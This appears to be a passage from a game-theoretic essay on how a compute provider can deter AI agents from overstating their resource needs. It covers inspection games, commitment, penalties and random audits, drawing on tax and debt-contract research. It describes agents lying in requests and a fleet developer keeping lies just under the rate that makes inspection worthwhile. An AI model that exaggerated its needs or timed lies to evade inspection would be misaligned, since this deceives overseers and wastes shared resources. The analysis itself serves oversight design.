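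Another option is a refundable deposit. An agent might put down 3 and get it back if it uses the large grant, so an honest agent loses nothing as long as its owner can advance the money. But metering shows use rather than need. A low-need agent gains 2 from the grant, so if faking usage costs it less than 2, it will request the grant, waste the compute and collect its deposit.

Tycoon, a system built at HP Labs, refunds in the opposite direction. Users bid credits from a limited budget for processor time and pay less than their bid if they leave part of their share idle (Lai, Rasmusson and colleagues, *Tycoon*, 2004). This is reasonable for processor time, which another program can use as soon as it becomes available, but the same refund for reserved memory would make an exaggerated request almost free. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their rule isn't strategyproof, since a user alone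 on a machine gets all of it for the smallest possible bid.

A price also has to affect somebody's behaviour. In *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) assume that money can't motivate an AI agent, because its preferences concern only its exchange with its user. A charge would then have to work through a user who notices the bill. A hard budget is more dependable, since even an agent that doesn't care about credits can't spend the same credit twice.

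### When AI writes the justification

Providers often ask for effort instead of money, usually by requiring a written case. Immorlica and colleagues argue that AI assistance undermines such signals, using the example of a professor who writes recommendation letters. Half the students are strong and half are typical. The effort of writing a strong letter lowers the professor's payoff by 4. The professor gains 10 if an employer hires a strong student and 6 if it hires a typical one, while the employer gains 1 from a strong student and loses 2 on a typical one.

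In the informative equilibrium, the professor writes strong letters for all the strong students and half the typical ones. Two thirds of strong letters are then deserved, which makes the employer indifferent about whether to act on one. The employer acts on two thirds of the strong letters, which makes the professor indifferent about whether to write one for a typical student, since 6 × 2/3 = 4.

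Now suppose an AI assistant cuts the effort of writing a strong letter from 4 to 1. If the employer still acted on two thirds of strong letters, the professor would write one for everybody. To restore the balance, the employer must act on only one in six. The professor's average payoff falls from 4/3 to 1/3, even though each letter takes less work, because the professor can't credibly promise not to use the assistant.

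The same thing happens to written justifications in the running example. Suppose high-need agents gain 5 and low-need agents gain 2, and a convincing justification is equally hard for both to write.

| Cost of a convincing justification | Low-need agents that write one | Requests granted | High-need agent's net gain | Provider's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | all | 3 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 64% | 50% | 1.5 | 0 |
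| 0.2 | 64% | 10% | 0.3 | 0 |

As with a weak aversion to lying, the provider gains nothing once writing a justification takes too little effort to deter low-need agents, and the less effort justifications take, the more of them the provider refuses. Biologists call this partly honest outcome a hybrid equilibrium. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated evolution in thousands of random versions of the Sidney game and found that the hybrid equilibrium emerges far more often than fully honest costly signalling.

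Language-model agents are probably near the bottom of the table, or below it. A thousand-word justification takes roughly 1,300 tokens, less than a thousandth of the two million the migration agent wants. Demanding longer documents won't help much, because a low-need agent can write them as easily as a high-need one. Lachmann and colleagues observe that signallers tend to find less costly ways to send the same signal, but can't reduce a cost that the receiver imposes. A wait or a charge in credits is therefore more reliable than an essay.

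A justification can still be useful if it shows the provider what to check. The migration agent could name the test that loads the year of transactions and the line where memory runs out. Those details take no more effort to write than vague ones, but they would let the provider open one file instead of three hundred.

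## How much lying and inspecting should be expected if the provider cannot commit?

A justification that names the file to open makes inspection easier, but the provider still has to decide whether to open it. Suppose the provider can inspect any request but hasn't committed to doing so. In the running example, inspection costs 1 and the provider loses 4 by giving a large grant to a low-need agent, so inspection is worthwhile only if enough requests are false. How many are false depends in turn on how often the provider inspects.

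Economists call this an inspection game. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that the simplest version has only one equilibrium, which is in mixed strategies, with some violations and some inspections.

### Finding the two rates

Take the low-need agent first. Let b be the share of requests that the provider inspects. A false claim gains the agent 2 if the provider doesn't inspect and loses it 3 if the provider does, while not asking gives it 0. The agent is indifferent if

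2(1 − b) − 3b = 0, so b = 2/(2 + 3) = 40%.

If the provider inspected less than this, every low-need agent would ask, and if it inspected more, none would.

Let m be the share of requests that are false. Inspecting a request always costs the provider 1, and it saves the provider 4 if the request is false. The provider is therefore indifferent between inspecting and granting without inspecting when 4m = 1, so m is 25%.

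High-need agents, who make up 30% of all agents, always ask because they get the grant whether or not the provider inspects. For a quarter of requests to be false, another 10% of all agents must be making false requests. Since 70% of agents have low need, one low-need agent in seven lies.

40% of agents ask for the large grant. Granting a request without inspection earns the provider 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 4 = 3.5 on average, and inspecting it first earns the same. The provider's payoff is therefore 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.4 per agent, which is 0.4 less than with full information. Of this loss, 0.24 comes from wasted grants: 10% of agents lie, 60% of them escape inspection, and each uninspected lie lowers the provider's payoff by 4. The other 0.16 comes from inspecting 40% of the requests.

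The provider does much better than the 0 it earns when it can't inspect. High-need agents get their full 2. Low-need agents get nothing on average, because the penalties cancel out their gains from successful lies. This is the only equilibrium in which the provider makes any large grants.

The agent's potential gains and losses determine the inspection rate, and the provider's costs determine the share of false claims. Most of the surprising results below arise because each party's rate depends on the other's payoffs.

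### Why a bigger penalty may not reduce lying

Suppose the penalty doubles from 3 to 6. The low-need agent is now indifferent between lying and telling the truth at an inspection rate of 2/(2 + 6) = 25%. The provider's trade-off hasn't changed, so a quarter of requests are still false and one low-need agent in seven lies. If the provider kept inspecting 40% of requests, lying would stop and inspection would become pointless, so it inspects less until low-need agents are indifferent again. Its payoff stays at 1.4, although wasted grants now account for 0.30 of the loss and inspection for 0.10.

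*The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) uses a model of this kind to correct earlier work on tax evasion, which had treated the chance of an audit as fixed. In the model, a taxpayer has a high or low income and reports one or the other. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, sees the report and then decides whether to audit. It tries to maximize revenue net of audit costs and can't commit to an audit rate. If taxpayers are indifferent to risk, the IRS audits a share of low-income reports equal to the tax saved by lying divided by the sum of that saving and the fine, which is the same formula as 2/(2 + 3).

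In their main model, however, a higher fine reduces evasion because the IRS collects the fine and so has more to gain from an audit. When they assume instead that the IRS cares only about how much hidden income it uncovers, evasion doesn't depend on the fine.

The same distinction applies to compute. If the penalty of 3 were paid to the provider in credits it valued, catching a false claim would be worth 4 + 3 = 7 to the provider. False claims would fall to one request in seven, and the provider would earn 1.6. Doubling the payment would then cut false claims to one in ten. A lower reward in training or a worse place in the queue brings the provider nothing, so making either harsher does not change how often agents lie.

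Inspection itself may also burden the agent, for example by making it wait for the result. Graetz and colleagues find that such a burden lowers the audit rate but does not affect evasion. The burden acts as an extra penalty that honest claimants also bear.

The provider does need some penalty, even if its size doesn't matter. *Agency Budgets, Cost Information, and Auditing* (Banks, 1989) studies a government agency that alone knows what its services cost. The agency requests a budget, and the legislature accepts the request, rejects it or pays for an audit. After an audit, the agency gets only its true cost. In a second version, the legislature can also discipline requests by making a counteroffer. In both versions, the legislature audits a request only if it expects the audit to be worth the cost.

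An agent that faces no penalty loses nothing by asking when its need is low. In the running example, all the low-need agents would ask if the provider left even a few requests uninspected, so the provider has to inspect every one. If they all ask anyway, the provider earns only 0.3 × 6 − 1 = 0.8. Any penalty, however small, brings the provider's payoff back to 1.4.

### What cheaper inspection changes

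Lowering the cost of inspection reduces lying but doesn't make the provider inspect a larger share of requests. The table shows the results for the running example at different costs.

| Cost of inspection | Share of requests that are false | Low-need agents that lie | Inspections per 100 requests | Inspections per 100 agents | Provider's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 6% | 40 | 14 | 1.63 |
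| 1 | 25% | 14% | 40 | 16 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 50% | 43% | 40 | 24 | 0.60 |
| just under 2.4 | 60% | 64% | 40 | 30 | almost 0 |
| above 2.4 | no stable share | no stable share | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When inspections cost more, the provider carries out more of them, because more agents make requests. Graetz and colleagues find the same for taxes, where costlier audits raise evasion, leave the audit rate for low-income reports unchanged and increase the total number of audits. A provider that judged its controls by the number of inspections would therefore think they were working better when they were working worse.

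If an inspection costs more than 2.4, the provider never inspects, and declarations go back to being cheap talk. Inspection is most valuable when the provider's belief is at the break-even point of 0.4. Granting and refusing are then both worth 0, while finding out the truth is worth 0.4 × 6 = 2.4.

The provider can also end up refusing everyone at somewhat lower inspection costs. If every agent asks, only 30% of requests are genuine, so inspecting one is worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. At any cost between 1.8 and 2.4, a provider that expects every agent to ask will refuse without inspecting. Low-need agents then lose nothing by asking, so the provider's expectation holds. The outcome in the table is also stable at these costs, and the payoffs don't determine which of the two will occur.

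### When most requests are genuine

As long as the provider inspects at all, false claims make up a quarter of requests, however common high need is. The number of false requests therefore rises with the number of genuine ones. One in seven low-need agents lies when 30% of agents have high need, half lie at 60%, and all lie at 75%. Above 75%, there are too few low-need agents to make inspection worthwhile, so everyone claims high need, the provider never inspects, and every request succeeds. At 80%, the provider earns 4.0, compared with 4.8 under full information.

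Having fewer honest agents may similarly not increase total lying. Graetz and colleagues assume that some taxpayers always report truthfully and the rest lie whenever it pays. In their model, if the share of truthful taxpayers falls, total evasion stays the same because each of the others lies less often. They call this conclusion provocative and warn against basing policy on such a simple model.

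Applied to the running example, it means that training some agents to be honest may achieve nothing for the provider. If half of the low-need agents never lie, the other half lie twice as often, and the provider still earns 1.4. Its payoff starts to rise only when more than six in seven low-need agents are honest. By then the rest all lie, but there are too few of them to justify inspection. If 95% are honest, the provider earns 1.66. (Agents that overstate their needs by mistake are a separate problem, since no inspection rate deters them.)

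### When the provider can't inspect enough

So far, the provider could inspect as many requests as it liked. Graetz and colleagues also consider an IRS whose budget is too small to reach the audit rate that deters lying, and find that every taxpayer willing to lie then does so. This sudden jump in evasion results largely from allowing only two income levels. When they let income take any value in a range, a smaller budget makes taxpayers understate their income by more, but evasion rises gradually.

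In the running example, the provider can refuse requests it hasn't inspected, which keeps some low-need agents from lying, but a shortage of reviewers still hurts both the provider and high-need agents. The provider normally inspects 16 of every 100 agents. If it has reviewers for only 10, low-need agents lie more and more until 60% of requests are false, and the provider grants just 23% of the requests it doesn't inspect. Its payoff drops from 1.4 to 0.14, and only a third of high-need agents get the large grant.

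In the version with a range of incomes, the IRS audits low reports more often than high ones, and everyone understates their income, with the lowest earners understating by the most. Agents want to declare more rather than less, so the provider would inspect larger requests more often. All agents would exaggerate their needs, and those with the largest needs would exaggerate most.

### Giving the provider a reason to inspect

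An inspector does better if it can commit to its inspection rate. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows this for an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over many periods. If the inspector can commit, the other player obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. A provider that can't commit has to ensure that inspecting is in its own interest.

*Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) studies a principal who cannot commit in advance to auditing an agent. The agent knows whether its production costs will be low or high. The contract sets an output and a payment for each case, and the principal may pay for an audit after production. An agent with low costs can pretend to have high ones by producing the output set for high costs and collecting the higher payment.

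If the principal can commit to an audit policy, the best contract sets the high-cost output below the full-information level, which makes it less profitable for a low-cost agent to claim high costs. Khalil finds that without commitment the principal should set it above that level. The reasoning is in an earlier version of the paper, included in Khalil (1991), *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts*. An audit that exposes a low-cost agent saves the principal the difference between the high-cost payment and the agent's true cost. This difference grows with the output, so a larger output gives the principal a stronger reason to audit, and the agent cheats less. The principal still audits more often than it would with commitment. The agent earns nothing extra from its private information, just as the low-need agents in the running example gain nothing on average.

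Having more to lose can help a resource provider in the same way. Suppose the provider loses 5 instead of 4 when a large grant is wasted. Inspection is now worthwhile once 20% of requests are false, so low-need agents lie less often, and the provider's payoff rises slightly, from 1.4 to 1.425. A provider might raise its loss this way by making the large grant larger, but the gain is small enough to vanish if the extra size also takes 0.1 off the value of each high-need grant. Graetz and colleagues report a related effect in taxation. Raising the tax on high incomes makes evasion more tempting but audits more profitable, and the second effect is stronger, so evasion falls.

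*Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) shows that a principal that cannot commit to an audit policy can generally do better still if the agent reports to a mediator. The mediator picks a contract at random, with odds that depend on the report, and the principal sees only the contract. This controls how much the principal learns before deciding whether to audit. A provider could use a program as the mediator, as long as the provider couldn't read the program's logs.

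### Do real agents randomise?

Few schedulers decide at random which requests to check, and it's hard to see why one that did would inspect 40% of them. In equilibrium, the provider earns 3.5 per request whether it inspects all of them or none, so its own payoff gives it no reason to choose that rate. The rate is 40% because that makes low-need agents indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

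The usual interpretation is that the rates describe a population. For example, one low-need agent in seven may always claim a high need, while the other six never do. If more than a quarter of high-need claims are false, providers gain by inspecting, so they inspect more. Developers then reconfigure agents that keep incurring penalties. These adjustments push the rates back towards equilibrium, although the rates may overshoot and keep oscillating around it.

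Small differences in circumstances can also replace deliberate randomisation. In Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026), *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, each person who receives a claim has a private cost of checking it and checks only if that cost is low enough. In the running example, suppose the cost of inspection is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how busy the reviewers are. The provider then inspects whenever the cost is below 0.9, which happens 40% of the time. It never randomises, but an agent that can't see the reviewers' workload faces the same odds of inspection as before. False claims settle at 22.5% of requests.

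The population reading is less convincing if all the agents are copies of one model with the same instructions. The copies won't all behave alike, because their contexts differ and language models usually pick their words with some randomness. But the share that lies will move towards one in seven only if somebody adjusts the agents in response to inspections. Until then, the share could be anything from none to all. The provider would do better to estimate it from past inspections than to assume the equilibrium figure.

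A developer that controls the whole fleet might also depart from the equilibrium by keeping false claims just below a quarter of requests. The provider would then never find inspection worthwhile, and every lie would succeed. The provider would still earn about 1.4, but its whole loss would come from wasted grants, and low-need agents would gain 2 from each lie. The developer would have to resist adding more lies, since each one also looks profitable while nobody is inspecting.

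### When agents respond to cheaper checks by revealing less

In a Bayesian persuasion game, a sender commits in advance to how its messages will depend on the facts, as this developer does. Lukyanov and Safaryan add costly checks to such a game. Their sender wants receivers to accept something, such as a product. Before it knows the truth, the sender chooses how informative its public evidence will be, and more informative evidence costs it more. Receivers see the evidence, decide whether to pay to learn the truth, and then accept or reject.

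A check can hurt the sender by exposing a bad product that receivers would have accepted. It can also help the sender by showing receivers that a product they would have rejected is good. In the second case, the receivers do work that the sender would otherwise have had to do. When public evidence is hard to produce, easier checks can therefore lead the sender to provide less of it.

When checks become cheaper, receivers may check more often but end up worse informed. For example, using Lukyanov and Safaryan's formulas, suppose that the product is good with probability 0.3, that a receiver loses 1 by deciding wrongly, and that evidence is fairly expensive for the sender (2.4 on their scale). If a check costs 0.36 on average, the sender's evidence shows that the product is bad 40% of the time and otherwise leaves receivers with even odds that it is good. Receivers then check in 42% of cases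 and know the truth in 82%. If the average cost of a check falls to 0.25, the sender provides no evidence, and receivers check in 60% of cases and know the truth only in those. Their average loss, including the cost of checking, rises from 0.195 to 0.21, and the sender also does worse.

In the running example, easier inspection always helps the provider, because agents send only a bare request and have no evidence to withhold. A provider whose agents attach memory logs is closer to Lukyanov and Safaryan's receivers. If logs take real effort to produce, a developer may stop having its agents produce them once the provider can easily check memory needs for itself.

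## What does a provider gain by committing to an inspection rule?

So far, the provider has decided whether to inspect only after seeing a request. Suppose instead that it binds itself in advance to inspect a random 40% of requests for the large grant and approve the rest. In the running example, that is the rate at which a low-need agent gains nothing on average from a false claim. Honesty is a best response, and models of this kind usually assume that an indifferent agent tells the truth. (Inspecting 41% would make honesty strictly better and cost almost nothing extra.)

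With commitment, only high-need agents ask, so the provider earns 0.3 × (6 − 0.4) = 1.68 per agent. It earns 1.4 without commitment, and 1.5 if it inspects every request and low-need agents stay honest. The provider inspects 40% of requests with or without commitment, but with commitment no low-need agent lies, which saves 0.24 per agent in wasted grants and 0.04 in inspections of false claims.

### Why it is enough to consider honest rules

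The provider doesn't need to look for a rule that tolerates some lying and corrects for it. By the revelation principle, anything it can achieve with agents that lie, it can also achieve with agents that tell the truth.

Suppose a scheduler halves every memory request to offset agents' expected doubling. An agent that needs 16 gigabytes declares 32 and gets 16. The scheduler could instead grant exactly what agents declare. If declaring 32 to get 16 was the agent's best choice before, declaring 16 to get 16 is its best choice now, since the same grants are available. In general, the new rule calculates what an agent with the declared need would have declared under the old rule, then responds as the old rule would have. The agent can't gain by lying, because an honest declaration already gets it the same result as its best lie under the old rule.

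The provider can therefore limit its search to rules that make honesty worthwhile. In the running example, the 40% rule is the best of these. To inspect less, the provider would have to refuse some genuine requests or reward low-need agents for staying honest, and either way it would lose more than it saved by inspecting less.

The principle depends on commitment, because a provider free to change its inspection rule would stop inspecting once every agent was honest, and false claims would return. It also assumes that agents know their own needs.

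### What the promise is worth

The table compares the two kinds of provider in variants of the running example.

| Variant | Inspection rate that deters lying | Payoff with commitment | Payoff without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection costs 1, penalty 3 | 40% | 1.68 | 1.40 |
| Inspection costs 1, penalty 6 | 25% | 1.725 | 1.40 |
| Inspection costs 3, penalty 3 | 40% | 1.44 | 0 |
| Inspection costs 1, no penalty | 100% | 1.50 | 0.80 to 1.40 |

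A bigger penalty now helps the provider, because it can inspect less without any agent starting to lie. With no penalty, it still has to inspect every request.

Commitment is worth most when inspection is expensive. Without commitment, the provider stops inspecting once an inspection costs 2.4, but with it, inspection remains worthwhile up to a cost of 15, even though a wasted grant loses only 4. A provider that decides case by case weighs the cost of an inspection against the chance of catching one lie, whereas a committed provider also counts all the lies that the rule prevents.

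A committed provider needs to know how much the penalty matters to the agents. Suppose it inspects 40% of requests, believing that agents count the penalty as a loss of 3, when they really count it as a loss of 2. Every low-need agent then gains by lying, and the provider loses 0.28 per agent, so it would do better to refuse everyone. Inspecting half of all requests would guard against this mistake and still earn 1.65 if the loss turned out to be 3. Since the extra inspections reduce earnings so little, a provider that isn't sure how much the penalty matters to its agents should probably inspect more than the formula gives.

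### From debt contracts to random audits

Economists call this problem costly state verification, because one party knows the facts (the "state") and the other can verify them only at a cost. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies two people who want to share the risk of an uncertain income that only one of them sees. They agree in advance when to verify the income and how much the person who receives it will pay the other.

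If nobody verifies the income, the payment can't depend on it, because the payer would report whichever income led to the smallest payment. The payer therefore owes a fixed sum unless she asks for verification, and she asks only if she can then pay less. Townsend shows, under some further assumptions, that verification happens only when income is below a threshold. He also proves a version of the revelation principle for this setting, which says that any contract can be replaced by one that leads to the same payments and that nobody has a reason to break.

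The arrangement resembles ordinary debt, which Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, show is the best contract in a simple model of borrowing. The borrower repays a fixed sum if the project earns enough. Otherwise it declares bankruptcy, and the lender audits it and takes whatever is left. A review by Attar and Campioni, *Costly State Verification and Debt Contracts*, explains the argument step by step.

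Suppose a project is equally likely to return any amount from 0 to 100, an audit costs the lender 5, and the lender must get back 30 on average. A fixed repayment of 40 achieves this. The lender receives 40 in 60% of cases. In the other 40%, it recovers 20 on average and spends 5 on the audit, so its average is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 15 = 30.

An agent gains by overstating how much compute it needs, whereas a borrower gains by understating how much money it has. The provider would therefore give every agent a standard allowance without checking, and inspect every agent that asks for more.

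Townsend himself noticed that contracts of this kind require more verification than necessary. If verification is certain, somebody who falsely reports a low income is strictly worse off than if she had told the truth, so the parties can make verification slightly less likely and save money without making lies attractive. In the running example, likewise, an agent loses 3 by lying if every request is inspected, although a loss of 0 is enough to deter it. Townsend imagines using a machine or urn to determine when to verify, with odds known to both parties. If punishments could be unlimited in severity, verification could become almost arbitrarily rare.

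Border and Sobel's *Samurai Accountant* (1987) works out efficient random audits for a principal that demands payment from someone whose wealth it doesn't know. The richer the person claims to be, the more they pay and the less likely they are to be audited. They also get a rebate after an audit. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png reached similar conclusions in 1989 for people who dislike risk. Attar and Campioni report that in Mookherjee and Png's model, the principal never audits the reports that lead to the highest payment and audits all others at random. Debt contracts are then not optimal, because there is no threshold below which an audit is certain. For compute, this suggests that the smallest requests should go unchecked and that larger ones should be inspected more often, but not always.

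### Why honest agents should gain from an inspection

The rebate in these models rewards agents who have done nothing except tell the truth. It makes lying less attractive because a liar can gain only if the provider doesn't inspect the request. If the provider moves some of the honest agent's benefit from uninspected requests to inspected ones, the honest agent gets as much as before on average and the liar gets less.

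In the running example, suppose the provider charges 0.5 in credits for a large grant that it doesn't inspect, and pays a bonus of 1 to an agent whose claim an inspection confirms. An uninspected lie now gains only 1.5, so inspecting a third of requests is enough to deter lying. The charges and bonuses cancel out on average, so high-need agents still gain 2, and the provider earns 0.3 × (6 − 1/3) = 1.70.

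The provider could go further with a charge of 1.9. It would then need to inspect only about 3% of requests, but the bonus that compensates honest agents would rise to 57. As the charge approaches 2, inspections become rarer and the bonus grows, so the provider can always improve slightly on the rule it has chosen.

Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues prove in *Clause for Concern* that contracts with random inspection have this problem in general. In one of their examples, a customer pays an AI service to write code but can't see whether it uses a strong model or a cheap one. The customer can check at no cost whether the code compiles, or pay a person to review it. Here the service hides an action rather than declaring a need, but the arithmetic is similar. If the customer can commit to inspection probabilities, and inspection is worth using at all, the customer can always save a little by inspecting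 less often and paying more when an inspection goes well. So no best contract exists, and the nearly best ones pay enormous sums very rarely. A real budget couldn't cover those sums, and a cautious contractor wouldn't accept the risk.

A best contract exists again if the customer either can't commit to inspection probabilities or isn't allowed to pay more after an inspection than without one. In one of Garbuz and colleagues' examples, the best contract without randomness costs the customer 6.6 in total. If the customer can't pay more after inspecting, it inspects one of the two possible signals 62.5% of the time, and its total cost falls to 6.375. If it can't commit to probabilities, it inspects that signal 52.5% of the time, and the total is 6.315. Randomness therefore saves only about 3% or 4% in this example.

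The cost of inspection can also cancel the entire gain from the work. Garbuz and colleagues describe work that costs 1 to do well and is worth 2 to the customer, but only an inspection costing 1 can tell good work from bad. That inspection uses up the surplus of 1, so the customer gains nothing.

### When the provider can only decide how much to grant

A scheduler often can't pay bonuses or collect charges and can only choose how much to grant. Capital budgeting inside a company is a close parallel. In a 1996 model by Milton Harris and Artur Raviv, division managers know how productive new capital would be and always want more of it. They submit requests to headquarters, which may audit them. Divisions tend to get too little capital when it would be very productive and too much when it wouldn't.

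Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, rules out payments and asks what each kind of commitment is worth. In the paper's example, a regulator sets pollution limits for firms. Each firm knows the strictest limit it could operate under, would like a looser one, and shuts down or leaves if the limit is too strict. The regulator would like to set each firm's limit at the strictest level the firm could operate under, and can pay to find out what that level is.

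The model describes a provider whose agents all want as much as possible if we treat the limit as a grant and the strictest limit an agent can tolerate as its need. It assumes that a grant below the need is useless to both the agent and the provider, and that the provider gains less from serving agents with greater needs. The second assumption seems reasonable if agents with larger grants use more hardware but don't complete more valuable tasks.

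If the provider can commit to both grants and inspections, the best rule divides the agents into up to three groups by need. The provider gives those with the lowest needs the same grant, which is enough for any of them, without inspecting them. It refuses those with the highest needs, also without inspection. It inspects those in between at random and gives them more than they need whether or not it inspects them. The grant is larger after an inspection, and this extra compute is another form of the rebate described earlier.

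Random inspection works here even though a liar's only punishment is to lose the grant, because honest agents with low needs receive more than they need and so have something to lose by lying. In the running example, however, an honest low-need agent gets 0, so the provider has to inspect everyone if there is no penalty. If the ordinary allowance were worth 1 to the agent and a caught liar forfeited it, inspecting two thirds of requests would be enough.

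Ahmadzadeh also shows that the provider should almost never inspect with certainty. Cutting the chance of inspection from 100% to 99% saves 1% of the inspection cost. The provider must then slightly enlarge some grants to keep agents honest, but a grant just above what an agent needs is almost as good for the provider as an exact one, so the provider saves more than it loses.

### Committing to grants but not to inspections

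If Ahmadzadeh's provider can commit to the grants but not to the inspections, its best outcome is the same as under the best rule without random inspection. It inspects every agent in the middle group and gives each exactly what it needs.

The provider makes these inspections credible by promising that if an agent's message calls for an inspection and the provider skips it, the agent will get a grant too small to be useful. Skipping the inspection would save its cost but lose the value of serving the agent, so the provider inspects.

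In the running example, the promise would be to make no large grant without an inspection on file. The provider gets 5 from a genuine request if it inspects and 0 if it doesn't, so it inspects every request and earns 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. That is less than the 1.68 it earns with full commitment but more than the 1.4 it earns with no commitment. Inspecting at random can't raise the 1.5, because the provider would do so only if inspecting and not inspecting were equally good for it, and it would then earn no more than by inspecting every request.

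A provider that can commit to inspections but not to grants does no better than one that can commit to both, and sometimes does worse. Ahmadzadeh illustrates this with the first phase of the European Union's emissions trading system, from 2005 to 2007, in which auditors reliably verified emissions but governments gave in to industry and handed out too many free allowances. In the model, once a provider that wants to refuse the neediest agents has decided not to inspect them, it may be tempted to enlarge the uninspected grant and serve some of them. To remove the temptation, it may have to inspect some agents it would rather refuse. This problem disappears if inspection costs so little that even the neediest agents are worth serving.

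A numerical example shows when the provider can manage without commitment. Suppose needs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for 64 gigabytes. Serving an agent with need t is worth 0.2 × (1 − t) to the provider, minus the square of any amount granted beyond t. An inspection costs 0.04. Under the best rule without randomness, agents that need up to 12.8 gigabytes get 12.8 without inspection. The provider inspects agents that need between 12.8 and 51.2 gigabytes, grants them exactly what they need, and refuses the rest. At the lower boundary, the squared excess for an agent that needs nothing, 0.2², equals the inspection cost. At the upper boundary, the value of serving an agent equals the inspection cost.

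With these numbers, the provider would choose to follow the rule even if it hadn't committed to it. An agent in the middle group in effect asks for an inspection instead of declaring an amount, so the provider has to inspect to learn how much to grant. In the two-type example, by contrast, the provider already learns everything from an honest request, and an inspection can only confirm it. A provider that can't commit may therefore do better by letting agents ask for more than the standard allowance without naming an amount, then inspecting to find the amount, than by checking amounts they declare.

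### Inspecting what the agent proposes

Sometimes a provider has to choose among many options, and the agent knows which would suit the task. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues (2025) study a principal that commits in advance to how it will respond to an agent's proposal. The agent may lie about how good the proposed option is. The principal can inspect that option, inspect others, or choose one without inspecting it.

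Suppose only one of twenty machine configurations works. The working one is worth 10 to the provider, and each inspection costs 1. Without the agent, the provider would need about ten inspections on average to find it, which would use up the whole gain. If the provider instead promises to inspect whatever configuration the agent proposes and accept it only if it works, the agent can get a machine only by naming the working one. The provider then earns 9 after a single inspection.

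Finding the best rule is computationally hard in general, so Hajiaghayi and colleagues look for simple rules that come close. If asking the agent is free, the provider can choose between two of them. It can inspect the agent's proposal and accept it if its value exceeds a threshold, or it can ignore the agent and take the option that is best on average, without inspecting anything. The better of these gives the provider at least a third of what the best possible rule would, whatever the agent's preferences. If all options cost the same to inspect, a simple rule can guarantee half. These guarantees are for the worst case, and typical results may be much better. They cover only rules without random inspection, and the paper leaves random rules as an open problem.

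### The temptation to stop

Once the 40% rule deters low-need agents from asking, the provider in the running example still pays for 12 inspections per 100 agents and finds no false claims. If it quietly stopped inspecting, it would earn 1.8 per agent instead of 1.68. But once developers noticed, low-need agents would start asking too, and a provider that still approved every request would lose 1 per agent.

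Developers would soon notice if inspections stopped altogether, because at a rate of 40%, the chance that ten requests in a row escape inspection is only 0.6%. A cut from 40% to 35% is enough to make lying profitable, but a developer would need several hundred requests to be reasonably sure it had happened. Ahmadzadeh similarly points out that courts can't easily tell whether a regulator has broken a promise to inspect at random.

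The provider may also lack the means to keep its promise. Ahmadzadeh cites the US Environmental Protection Agency, which enforces legally binding emission standards but can't guarantee that it will audit a fixed share of firms, because Congress decides its enforcement budget each year. A company's reviewers can likewise be moved to more urgent work, especially if many inspections in a row have found nothing.

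The provider is also tempted to withhold promised rewards. Suppose it has promised a little extra memory to agents whose claims it confirms. Once it knows that an agent needs 16 gigabytes, granting 20 looks like waste.

### Can software keep the promise?

A provider that cannot commit to an inspection rule may be able to solve the problem by giving someone else the authority to inspect. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government can do as well as it would with full commitment if it delegates income tax audit policy to a manager whose pay depends only on publicly observable totals. The government does worse if it keeps the authority and commits to the same totals itself.

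A compute provider could set up a separate inspection team, but it would have to choose the team's incentives carefully. A team that earns a bonus for each false claim it finds has no reason to inspect honest agents. Paying for each completed inspection solves that problem but also rewards careless inspections, so the provider might plant a few false requests to see whether the team catches them. A budget that the team can spend only on inspections also helps, because the provider then saves nothing by skipping one.

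None of these papers analyses the engineering ideas of publishing the inspection code or proving that the random draws are fair. Publishing the code would do little harm, since the rule is meant to work when agents know the inspection rate. But it would not prove that the provider runs the published version, or that nobody will change it later.

A verifiable draw would work like Townsend's urn. The provider could choose a secret number each morning and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which reveals nothing about the number but makes it impractical to substitute another one later. For each request, a program would combine the secret number with a random number supplied by the developer to determine whether to inspect. In the evening, the provider would reveal the secret number so that every developer could recompute the draws. Neither side could predict or steer the selection. The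 provider could still carry out the selected inspections carelessly, which recomputing the draws would not reveal.

A rule about grants may be the easiest to enforce. If the scheduler's code refuses any large grant that has no inspection report attached, an outsider can find violations from the list of grants and the reports alone, without estimating any probabilities. In Ahmadzadeh's model, it can also be enough for the provider to guarantee an inspection to every agent that requests one. That guarantee gives the provider as much as the best rule that doesn't inspect at random, provided that serving even the neediest agent is worth more than an inspection costs. In the running example, the grant rule requires 30 inspections per 100 agents instead of 12, so a promise that is easier to check would cost the provider an extra 0.18 per agent.

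## How should scarce compute be divided among several claimants?

The rules so far handle one request at a time, as if a grant to one agent took nothing from the others. Suppose instead that the provider has one free GPU server and several agents want it. Each agent knows its value, meaning how much the provider would gain by giving it the server, and wants the server whatever that value is. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) finds the best rule for this problem. In its model, the provider can commit to a rule and can learn any agent's value at a known inspection cost. The provider can't charge or pay the agents, and the only penalty for lying is losing the server. The paper's examples include a government choosing a town for a new hospital and a dean with one post to give to a department.

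### The favoured-agent rule

The provider picks one agent in advance as the favoured agent and sets a threshold. Each agent declares its value, and the provider subtracts the cost of inspecting that agent to get a net value. If no other agent's net value is above the threshold, the favoured agent gets the server without inspection. Otherwise, the provider inspects the agent with the highest net value, which may be the favoured one, and gives it the server if it told the truth.

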